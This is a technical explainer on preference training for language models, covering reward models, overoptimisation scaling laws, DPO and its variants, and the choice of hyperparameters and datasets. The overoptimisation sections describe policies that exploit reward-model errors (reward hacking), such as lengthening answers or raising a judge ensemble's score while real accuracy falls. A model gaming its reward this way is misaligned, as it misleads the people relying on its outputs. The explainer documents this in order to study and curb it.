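r(y) = log(P_best(y) / P_base(y)) + constant

An answer's score is log(P_best / P_base), where P_base is the probability that the policy writes the answer and P_best is the probability that the answer comes out as the best of N. If each individual answer is rare, the score is approximately (N − 1) log F plus a constant, where F is the share of the policy's answers that are no better. With N = 4, the scores of answers at the 90th and 60th percentiles differ by 3 × log(0.9/0.6), or about 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% preference for the higher-ranked answer. With N = 16, the gap for the same two answers is about 6.1 and the preference is 99.8%. The score therefore measures rank among one policy's answers, on a scale that N determines.

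The ranking is still correct, and larger gaps make it easier to learn from a few noisy examples. But with a larger N, nearly every pair includes one of the very best answers, so the reward model is rarely trained on comparisons between two middling answers. In practice, developers take the rejected answer from the same N samples. If they pick it at random, the learned gaps approach those of the simple case as N grows. If they pick the worst answer, the gaps approach those given by a formula that replaces P_base with the probability of being the worst of N.

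Pukdee and colleagues tested the trade-off with answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to UltraFeedback prompts. A larger N gave a more accurate reward model when there were few pairs. With more pairs, smaller values matched its accuracy but never exceeded it, although they did on synthetic data. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required 32,768 generated answers instead of 16,384. A large N therefore makes sense if labels are expensive, and a small one if an AI judge makes them cheap.

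The quality of the sampled answers also matters. Two answers get clearly different scores only if the policy often writes answers that fall between them. On GSM8K math problems, where the sampled answers were already strong, adding more of the highest-scoring ones made the reward model less accurate. The useful comparison was between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones, and extra excellent answers did not help separate them. The Olmo 3 team suspected a similar problem in their pool of strong models. Pukdee and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the reward models, not the effect on policies.

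### Overoptimisation

A policy trained on a reward model's scores also learns to exploit the reward model's errors. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra text stops being useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

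Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a substitute. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, played the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised an SFT policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL between the optimised and original policies, two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

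Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes the damage from the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25. The KL of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Halving β to 0.1 doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there.

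Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had lower values of β, so they could withstand more optimisation and reached a higher peak. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, while using four times as much new data improved results substantially.

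A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less from its starting point than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same KL. Two sizes are weak evidence, but the larger policy's smaller gain is what one would expect if a better model has fewer faults that a given reward model can correct.

The KL penalty slowed the policy down, but surprisingly, the gold score at any given distance from the starting point was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's errors) but limits how far the policy can improve.

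Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and asked how much each additional comparison buys. Their policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a finished instruct model. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They found that the highest achievable gain grows roughly as

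√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL. The reasoning behind the first term is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If quality follows a bell curve, even the best of 2M answers is expected to be no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. For 300,000 comparisons, that ceiling is about 5.2 standard deviations, and doubling the data raises it only to about 5.3. The permitted KL should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Allowing more invites overoptimisation, and allowing less leaves some of the possible gain unused.

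The measured peaks matched this slow growth as Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and still matched it when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fits almost as well as one in the square root of log M, so the exact formula is less certain than the strongly diminishing returns. The researchers used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning, but didn't train any policies.

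Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, because the gold score in all these experiments comes from another model, the curves can't capture cases where the labels themselves fail to reflect what people want.

Recent work is less clear about whether larger reward models still delay overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues fit their formula at three proxy sizes but don't directly compare the peaks. In Liu and colleagues' best-of-n tests on questions with known answers, accuracy kept rising with n for all the Skywork models, except the 1.7B one on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It rose even with the 0.6B model, so good data can apparently make up for some lack of size, at least at the values of n tested.

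Another approach is to combine several reward models, hoping that they make different mistakes. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes three ways to do this: average the scores, use the lowest one, or apply a penalty when the scores differ. The gain depends on how different the models are. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles are more robust if their members differ in the random seed of pretraining than if they share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. But even the members of the more varied ensembles share some errors, which a policy can exploit.

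*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this happening with models from four families. Each model judged the policy's solutions to GSM8K problems, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities of answering "Yes". This reward was smoother than one from a single judge, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The judges were prompted language models, not reward models trained on pairs, but the result suggests that averaging can't replace a check against correct answers.

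Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns from the kind of answers it has to score. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same total distance d over k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The benefit grows with β, which is larger when the proxy's errors do more damage.

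Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

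## How does a model learn directly from preference pairs?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the best-known method for training the policy on the pairs themselves. The paper starts from the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning and shows that a simple loss on preference pairs leads to the same optimal policy. The policy doesn't have to generate answers during training.

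### From the objective to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues call the penalty coefficient β instead of λ. (It is unrelated to the β in the overoptimisation curves.) KL is the average of log(π/π_ref), so for a single prompt the objective is to maximize the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into minimizing the average of

log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) )

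The denominator is the reference model's probability for the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all possible answers these products don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z(x), makes them a probability distribution. The quantity to minimize is then the KL between the policy and that distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy can't affect. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

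π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference model can give only two answers, a good one with probability 0.1 and reward 1, and a poor one with probability 0.9 and reward 0. With β = 1, the good answer's weight is 0.1 × e, or 0.27, and the poor one's is 0.9. Their sum is 1.17, so the best policy gives the good answer 23% of the time. With β = 0.25, the good answer's weight rises to 5.46, and the best policy gives it 86% of the time.

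Nobody can use this formula directly on a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different answers that are exactly 100 tokens long. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios of the two answers are 0.84 and −0.16. Adding log Z, which is 0.16, to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

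The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. With y_c as the chosen answer, y_r as the rejected one, and the policy in training in place of π*, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)) )

This is the loss for training a reward model, with β times the log-ratio as the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be converted to this form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding that amount changes neither the preferences the function implies nor its best policy, so scores of this form are general enough.

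The result applies to the ideal solution, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that there is enough data to learn them. A real dataset usually has two answers per prompt, and the loss does not directly constrain the probability of any other answer.

### One pair in numbers

Take a pair with these log-probabilities partway through training:

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio |
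|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −45 | −42 | 3 |
| Rejected | −48 | −50 | −2 |

The chosen answer is now about 20 times (e³) as probable as it was, and the rejected answer is about a seventh as probable, so the gap between their log-ratios is 5. With β = 0.1, the margin inside σ is 0.5, the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins is about 0.62, and the loss is 0.474. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

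Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by β and by a weight equal to the probability assigned to the wrong ranking, as in reward-model training. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the example. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without it could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss measures change from the reference model, not which answer the policy is more likely to write. Suppose the reference log-probabilities had been −60 for the chosen answer and −48 for the rejected one. The loss would still start at 0.693, as it does for every pair, even though the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability. After the same improvement of 5, the loss would again be 0.474, but the rejected answer would still be about 1,100 times as probable as the chosen one.

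### β and the reference model

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. A predicted preference of 90% for the chosen answer requires a margin of about 2.2. That means a gap between the log-ratios of 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01, so with the smaller value the loss keeps pushing the policy to change until the gap is much larger.

Lambert notes that in DPO, the dataset and β fix the intended distance from the reference model before training begins. Online reinforcement learning methods instead apply the KL penalty to newly sampled answers and can adjust it during the run.

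If the labels never disagree, a wider margin always lowers the loss, just as with a reward model. Some variants set a margin beyond which the loss rises. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) penalises the squared difference between the log-ratio gap and a target of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the worked example would already have zero loss, and widening the gap would increase the loss. Conservative DPO assumes that a fraction of the labels is wrong. If that fraction is 10%, the loss is lowest at a predicted preference of 90% and rises above that. Offset DPO requires a bigger margin for pairs with a stronger preference, which uses some of the information that the usual conversion of UltraFeedback discards.

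In the original recipe, the reference model is the SFT model that wrote the answers. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the resulting model as the reference, to reduce its mismatch with the data. This mismatch is common because datasets such as UltraFeedback contain answers from many other models. Because the reference model is frozen, developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory use by about half.

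### Dividing by length

A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Ordinary DPO uses this sum. The loss in the original paper does not divide it by length, although some papers describe it as length-normalised. A change of 0.01 in log-probability per token therefore adds up to 0.5 over a 50-token answer and 10 over a 1,000-token answer, so small per-token changes in a long answer can outweigh much larger ones in a short answer.

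Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer, written |y|:

margin = β · [ log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) / |y_c| − log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)) / |y_r| ]

The Tülu 3 team used this version with β = 5, while typical values for ordinary DPO are between 0.01 and 0.1. The larger β doesn't mean a tighter constraint, because each log-ratio is divided by the answer's length. If both answers in the worked example have 50 tokens, their log-ratios per token are 0.06 and −0.04. The gap is 0.1, and multiplying it by 5 gives a margin of 0.5, as before. For answers of equal length, a normalised β of 5 corresponds to an ordinary β of 5 divided by the length, which is 0.1 for 50 tokens and 0.01 for 500.

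The two losses treat the pair differently when its answers differ in length. If the rejected answer had 100 tokens, its log-ratio per token would be −0.02 and the normalised margin would fall to 0.4, while the ordinary margin would stay at 0.5.

A β chosen for one of the two versions works badly in the other. In ordinary DPO with β = 5, a gap of only 0.44 between the summed log-ratios predicts a 90% preference, so the policy would hardly change. In the normalised version with β = 0.1, the same prediction would take a gap of 22 per token, so the loss would never stop pushing the policy to change.

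Another length-normalised method, SimPO, also drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and requires the chosen one to lead by a set margin. In the example, with 50 tokens in each answer, the averages before training are −0.90 for the chosen answer and −0.96 for the rejected one. Unlike DPO, SimPO counts this initial lead of 0.06. ORPO needs no reference model either. It adds a term comparing the odds of the two answers to the SFT loss on the chosen answer, so a developer can run SFT and preference training together. There are many more variants, but in Lambert's view the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

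### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when both answers become less probable. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer in the example had gone from −45 to −48, and that of the rejected answer from −48 to −56. The log-ratios would be −3 and −8. Their gap would still be 5 and the loss still 0.474, but the chosen answer would be about 20 times less probable than before training.

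Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Several earlier papers had observed it, and Lambert shows a run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model where the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen answers falls. Since probabilities add up to 1, some other answers must become more likely. This is harmless if those answers are as good as the chosen one, such as the same sentence in slightly different words, but it can be disastrous if they are worse.

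Razin and colleagues tested whether long answers or large datasets were the cause by reducing the problem to one prompt and two one-token answers. The prompt gives a statement, and the model replies that it agrees or disagrees. They first ran SFT with the preferred tokens as the correct answers, then applied DPO to a single prompt, repeating this with ten different prompts. The table shows the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point.

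| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Other tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

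The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 mostly moved probability between tokens that mean the same thing, such as "Yes" with and without a space in front, so it was less harmful than its size suggests. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" was more harmful because it made "Yes" more likely.

Training on a preference pair can raise the score of a token that appears in neither answer, because of how a language model scores tokens. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, h. Each token has its own list, and its score is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Training on a pair moves h in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. In an invented case with two numbers per token, the first stands for negation and the second for how common the token is as a short reply. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1.2, 0) and "Yes"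 is (−1, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the subtraction gives (−0.2, 1), because the negation they share largely cancels. A step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 0.8 and lowers that of "Never" by 0.24, as intended. But it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1.2, so after enough steps "Yes" overtakes "No".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_c is the sum of the h lists over the chosen answer's tokens and H_r is the sum over the rejected answer's tokens, the score is

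CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. On UltraFeedback, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to the displacement, while other measures of similarity did not.

Displacement can also undo a behaviour that the pairs are meant to teach. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished instruct model, to refuse unsafe requests, using refusals as the preferred answers. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a test of unsafe requests, dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop and worked better than the common remedy of adding an SFT term to the loss to directly reward a higher probability for the preferred answer.

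This is a reason to prefer pairs whose answers clearly differ, as in the Olmo 3 pairs from a large and a small Qwen model. Pairs sampled from a single good model are riskier because its answers are often alike. But if the chosen answers are worse than what the policy would normally write, moving away from both answers may help, so a fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't proof of damage.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

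A policy trained with DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still learn accidental features of the pairs, such as the length of the chosen answers. The log-ratios act as a reward learned from a limited dataset, and the training loss evaluates them only on answers in that dataset.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports overoptimisation for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that stops training on a pair once the model favours the chosen answer by a set margin. Overoptimisation appeared consistently in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters as the allowed KL varied. IPO's fixed target also gives each pair a stopping point and was meant to curb overfitting, but such a stopping point evidently isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation. The researchers didn't have the computing power to test larger models.

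### How much the settings matter

A developer who runs DPO must choose β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model's weights. Many take both from a published recipe. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested how risky this is using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They ran SFT on the base models with the Olmo 3 project's instruction data, then DPO on about 259,000 pairs from Dolci Instruct DPO. They tried 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and β at each size, nine of them shared by all sizes.

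The evaluation used four judge-based chat tests (Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating from an AI judge) and seven capability benchmarks.

For the 4B model, the best setting gained 176 Elo points over the SFT checkpoint, so the judge would prefer its answers about 73% of the time. The best setting scored about 295 points above the worst and would win 84.5% of comparisons with it. The worst setting was therefore about 119 points below the SFT checkpoint and would win only about a third of comparisons with it. The pairs and the starting model were the same throughout, so whether preference training helped or hurt depended only on the settings.

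The gain of 176 is probably somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best of many settings and Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting only once. But random variation would have to be very large to explain a range of 295 points.

The best settings depended on both the size of the model and the kind of test:

| Qwen3 size | Chat tests: learning rate, β | Capability benchmarks: learning rate, β | All eleven tests: learning rate, β |
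|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 |

For models of 4B parameters and larger, the learning rate that scored best on the chat tests was five to ten times lower than the one that scored best on the capability benchmarks, so a developer who tunes for one kind of test gives up some performance on the other. Many of the best values, including every β of 0.01, were at the edge of the range tested, so the optimum may lie outside it.

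Validation loss, the loss on pairs kept out of training, was a poor guide to the best setting. Mahadik and colleagues score each choice of setting by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on 1,300 validation pairs gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.50 on the capability benchmarks. For the 0.6B model, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat results of all. Across all model sizes, the correlation between lower loss and better chat results was only 0.18.

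Part of the problem is that changing β changes the loss even when the policy's answers stay the same. In the worked example, the log-ratio gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.474 at β = 0.1 but 0.668 at β = 0.01. Comparing only settings with the same β didn't solve the problem, because the correlation with overall results then ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. Accuracy at ranking the training pairs, which doesn't depend on the scale of β, was a good guide for the two smallest models but a bad one for the rest.

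The chat tests ranked the settings more consistently than the capability benchmarks, which measure quite different skills. Average correlations between rankings were 0.47 to 0.84 for the chat tests and −0.10 to 0.27 for the benchmarks. On the combined chat score, rankings from a second judge, from another model family, had correlations of at least 0.90 with the first judge's for every model except the 0.6B one. There the correlation was negative, perhaps because the model's answers hardly differed between settings. As with AI labels, agreement between judges may come from shared biases.

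Settings that worked for one model often failed for another. On all eleven tests, the best of the nine shared settings for the 1.7B model was almost the worst for the 4B model, with a regret of 0.997. The best setting for the 0.6B model did much better on the far larger 8B model, with a regret of 0.287. For three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the rankings of the settings agreed with those for the Qwen model nearest in size only at the smallest size.

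The best settings also depended on the dataset. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared settings with UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. For the 8B and 14B models, the best setting for Dolci was the worst for UltraFeedback, and vice versa. With UltraFeedback, the highest learning rate tested worked best at every model size. This may be partly because UltraFeedback has fewer pairs, so one pass took 469 training steps instead of about 2,031.

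Comparisons that use the same training settings for every preference dataset, such as the one by Djuhera and colleagues, therefore need some caution. If each dataset has its own best settings, a dataset can look weak just because it needed a different learning rate.

Tuning doesn't require training every candidate to the end. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings across all eleven tests correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 for the 0.6B model and 0.63 for the 14B model. For the 4B model, the leading setting at that point also finished first. In simulations, search methods that use earlier results to pick the next setting beat random search, provided they had enough computing time to learn from several runs.

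### When part of the network moves by itself

DPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to the pairs, the learning rate or β. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at the chip company AMD. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network, using 2.8 billion of the model's 16 billion parameters. In each of 26 layers, a component called a router sends the token to six of 64 "experts", and two further experts process every token.

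Mixture-of-experts models need load balancing so that the router doesn't send most tokens to a few experts. Instella-MoE mainly does this by adding a small bias to each expert's routing score and adjusting it after every training step, up for underused experts and down for overused ones. It also adds a small term to the loss for the same purpose.

The team ran DPO on about 150,000 pairs of reasoning answers from the 7B version of Dolci Think DPO. The run converged normally, but the resulting model was less accurate than the SFT checkpoint. The same recipe did not reduce accuracy in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

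Liu and colleagues suspected that load balancing was the cause. Their learning rate for DPO was 8 × 10⁻⁸, over a thousand times lower than for SFT, so the weights changed very slowly. But the size of the bias adjustments suited earlier stages, when the weights changed much faster, so the router could send tokens to different experts before the experts had time to adapt.

They then compared two runs that differed only in whether load balancing was on. With it on, the router's top choice of expert differed from the SFT checkpoint's for 54% of tokens. With it off, the figure was 5%. They also measured the overlap between the two sets of six experts, dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.42 with load balancing, which corresponds to sharing between three and four of the six, and 0.94 without it. Turning load balancing off also fixed the accuracy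 problem, and the DPO checkpoint then improved on the SFT checkpoint on average:

| Test | SFT | DPO, load balancing off | Final model, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 71.4 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| GPQA | 59.4 | 62.7 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| MMLU | 80.8 | 81.7 | 81.3 |
| IFEval | 81.5 | 77.1 | 83.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 40.9 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
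| Average of twelve tests | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 |

The training table in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* lists β as 5.0. This value is reasonable for the length-normalised loss, but it would keep the policy almost unchanged in ordinary DPO.

Instella-MoE's 4.4-point drop on IFEval probably comes from the preference data, not from the router. In the same evaluation, Olmo 3 7B Think, a dense model with no router, lost 4.6 points on IFEval in its DPO stage, which used the same kind of pairs. Olmo's AlpacaEval 2 score also fell, by 1.5 points, while Instella-MoE's rose by 5.9.

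## How much does an SFT checkpoint gain from preference data?

Mahadik and colleagues' best DPO setting added 176 Elo points to an SFT checkpoint of Qwen3 4B on judged chat tests. Djuhera and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained eight SFT checkpoints on each of five open preference datasets and scored the results on 14 capability benchmarks with known answers. They kept each checkpoint's training settings the same across datasets.

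### Five datasets and eight checkpoints

TuluDPO, the largest dataset, is the Tülu 3 preference mix. ORPO, which shares its name with the training method, is a collection of high-scoring pairs from other open datasets. HelpSteer here means HelpSteer2. Djuhera and colleagues averaged its human ratings to decide which answer to mark as chosen. Code-Preference-Pairs pairs working, commented code with a version containing deliberately inserted bugs.

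The table gives average scores over the 14 benchmarks for two checkpoints that Djuhera and colleagues built themselves using the Tülu 3 SFT data. The number of updates is estimated from each dataset's size and the batch size of 128 pairs.

| Preference data | Approximate size | Updates in one pass | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
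| TuluDPO | 273,000 pairs | 2,130 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 44,000 pairs | 350 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 pairs | 470 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 11,000 prompts | 80 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 pairs | 430 | 50.16 | 58.11 |

TuluDPO added 3.87 points to the Llama average and 3.01 to the Qwen average. HelpSteer and the code pairs added less than half a point to the Llama average. Gains that small may be noise, since changing the random seed in SFT moved the Tülu 3 8B model's average by 0.3 points.

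The ranking partly reflects dataset size. Each model was trained for one pass over its dataset at the same learning rate, so the model trained on TuluDPO got about 25 times as many updates as the one trained on HelpSteer. HelpSteer might have done better with a higher learning rate or more passes.

But dataset size doesn't fully explain the differences, since ORPO has fewer pairs than UltraFeedback and still gave both models a slightly higher average score. About 29% of ORPO's prompts are math problems, compared with 4% of UltraFeedback's, and the Llama model scored 82.0% on GSM8K after training on ORPO and 78.5% after training on UltraFeedback.

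The other six checkpoints came from their developers, who had used different SFT data. TuluDPO raised the average score of all eight checkpoints, by a mean of 3.1 points. The smallest gain was 1.27 points, for SmolLM2 1.7B, and the largest was 4.34, for the smaller OLMo 2 1B, so model size is a poor predictor of the gain.

Preference training lowered the average in five of the 40 model-dataset combinations. SmolLM2 1.7B fell from 34.04 to 33.66 with HelpSteer and to 32.63 with the code pairs. SmolLM3 3B fell from 46.61 to 45.92 with the code pairs and, negligibly, to 46.51 with HelpSteer. Its largest drop, to 45.69, came from either ORPO or UltraFeedback. The paper's summary table lists this score under ORPO, but its detailed table lists it under UltraFeedback. The two tables swap these columns for all six of these models.

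### Where the gain falls

An average over 14 tests can hide large changes in opposite directions. These are the scores behind two of the Llama averages:

| Benchmark | What it tests | SFT | After TuluDPO | After code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 62.30 | 63.47 | 59.96 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 28.08 | 28.98 | 27.53 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 28.44 | 29.61 | 29.95 |
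| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 46.84 | 56.78 | 56.15 |
| ARC-C | School science | 54.95 | 57.93 | 45.05 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 38.59 | 40.46 | 36.07 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 43.25 | 41.93 | 41.53 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 60.41 | 64.85 | 53.38 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | 76.40 | 75.30 | 69.93 |
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 72.45 | 80.35 | 69.90 |
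| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 76.19 | 79.48 | 76.35 |
| MATH | Competition math | 12.08 | 22.66 | 15.11 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 57.93 | 67.24 | 70.68 |
| HumanEval+ | HumanEval with more tests | 43.29 | 46.36 | 50.61 |

MATH, TruthfulQA, HumanEval and IFEval account for about 70% of the total gain from TuluDPO. MMLU rises by only about one point, which is unsurprising because preference pairs mostly teach a model to choose between answers it can already write. MuSR and WinoGrande each fall by a little over a point. Both also fall for the Qwen model, though WinoGrande falls by only 0.2 points.

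Much of the rise on IFEval probably comes from the Tülu pairs in which the rejected answer breaks one of the prompt's constraints. None of the other four datasets raised the Llama model's IFEval score by more than 1.5 points, and three lowered it. The Qwen model's score rose with all five datasets, but it rose most with TuluDPO.

These gains are close to what the Tülu team measured on its own checkpoints, where IFEval rose by 8.3 points and MATH by 10.5. The MATH scores were about 20 points higher there, so the two groups must have run or scored the test differently. The HumanEval score rose by 9.3 points here, where only the first attempt at each problem counts, but fell by 2.3 in the Tülu team's evaluation. A developer shouldn't count on a coding gain from TuluDPO without knowing how the test is scored.

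The code pairs gave the Llama model the best programming scores of any dataset, including a HumanEval score 12.8 points above the SFT checkpoint's. But ARC-C fell by 9.9 points, HellaSwag by 7.0 and WinoGrande by 6.5. The average rose by only 0.07 because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The same pairs did far less damage to the Qwen model, whose ARC-C and HellaSwag scores rose slightly.

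### Checking the order of the pairs

A pair trains the model as intended only if the chosen answer really is better. Djuhera and colleagues checked this by scoring both answers in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The share was higher for the code pairs, perhaps because an inserted bug is easier to detect than a small difference in helpfulness.

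They then removed the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the label and repeated the training. The average benchmark score rose by 0.46 to 1.54 points for all five datasets on both the Llama and Qwen checkpoints. Filtering TuluDPO, for example, raised the Llama model's average from 53.96 to 54.94. Because the benchmarks have known answers, these gains are evidence independent of the reward model that the filter helps.

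This doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. Suppose 90% of the labels are right, the reward model is right about 80% of pairs, and their errors are unrelated. The label and reward model then agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%). The total, 74%, is within the range that Djuhera and colleagues found, even though only 10% of the labels are wrong. The filter would remove the other 26% of pairs, including more with correct labels (18% of all pairs) than with wrong ones (8%).

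Filtering can still improve a dataset even if most of the pairs it removes were correctly labelled. Of the pairs that remain, 72 out of 74 (97%) have the right label, up from 90% before filtering. But the filter removes a quarter of the data, including many close comparisons that were difficult for the reward model.

The errors are related. FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, so it had already learned from the GPT-4 labels it was checking, and TuluDPO also includes prompts from UltraFeedback. This kind of filter removes random errors much better than shared biases, such as a preference for long answers.

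Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with a Skywork reward model on TuluDPO and ORPO, and found that the gaps between chosen and rejected scores had similar distributions. This suggests that the two models disagree with the labels at similar rates, but they could still disagree on different pairs. A better check would be for people to examine a sample of the disputed pairs, using tools to verify facts and code.

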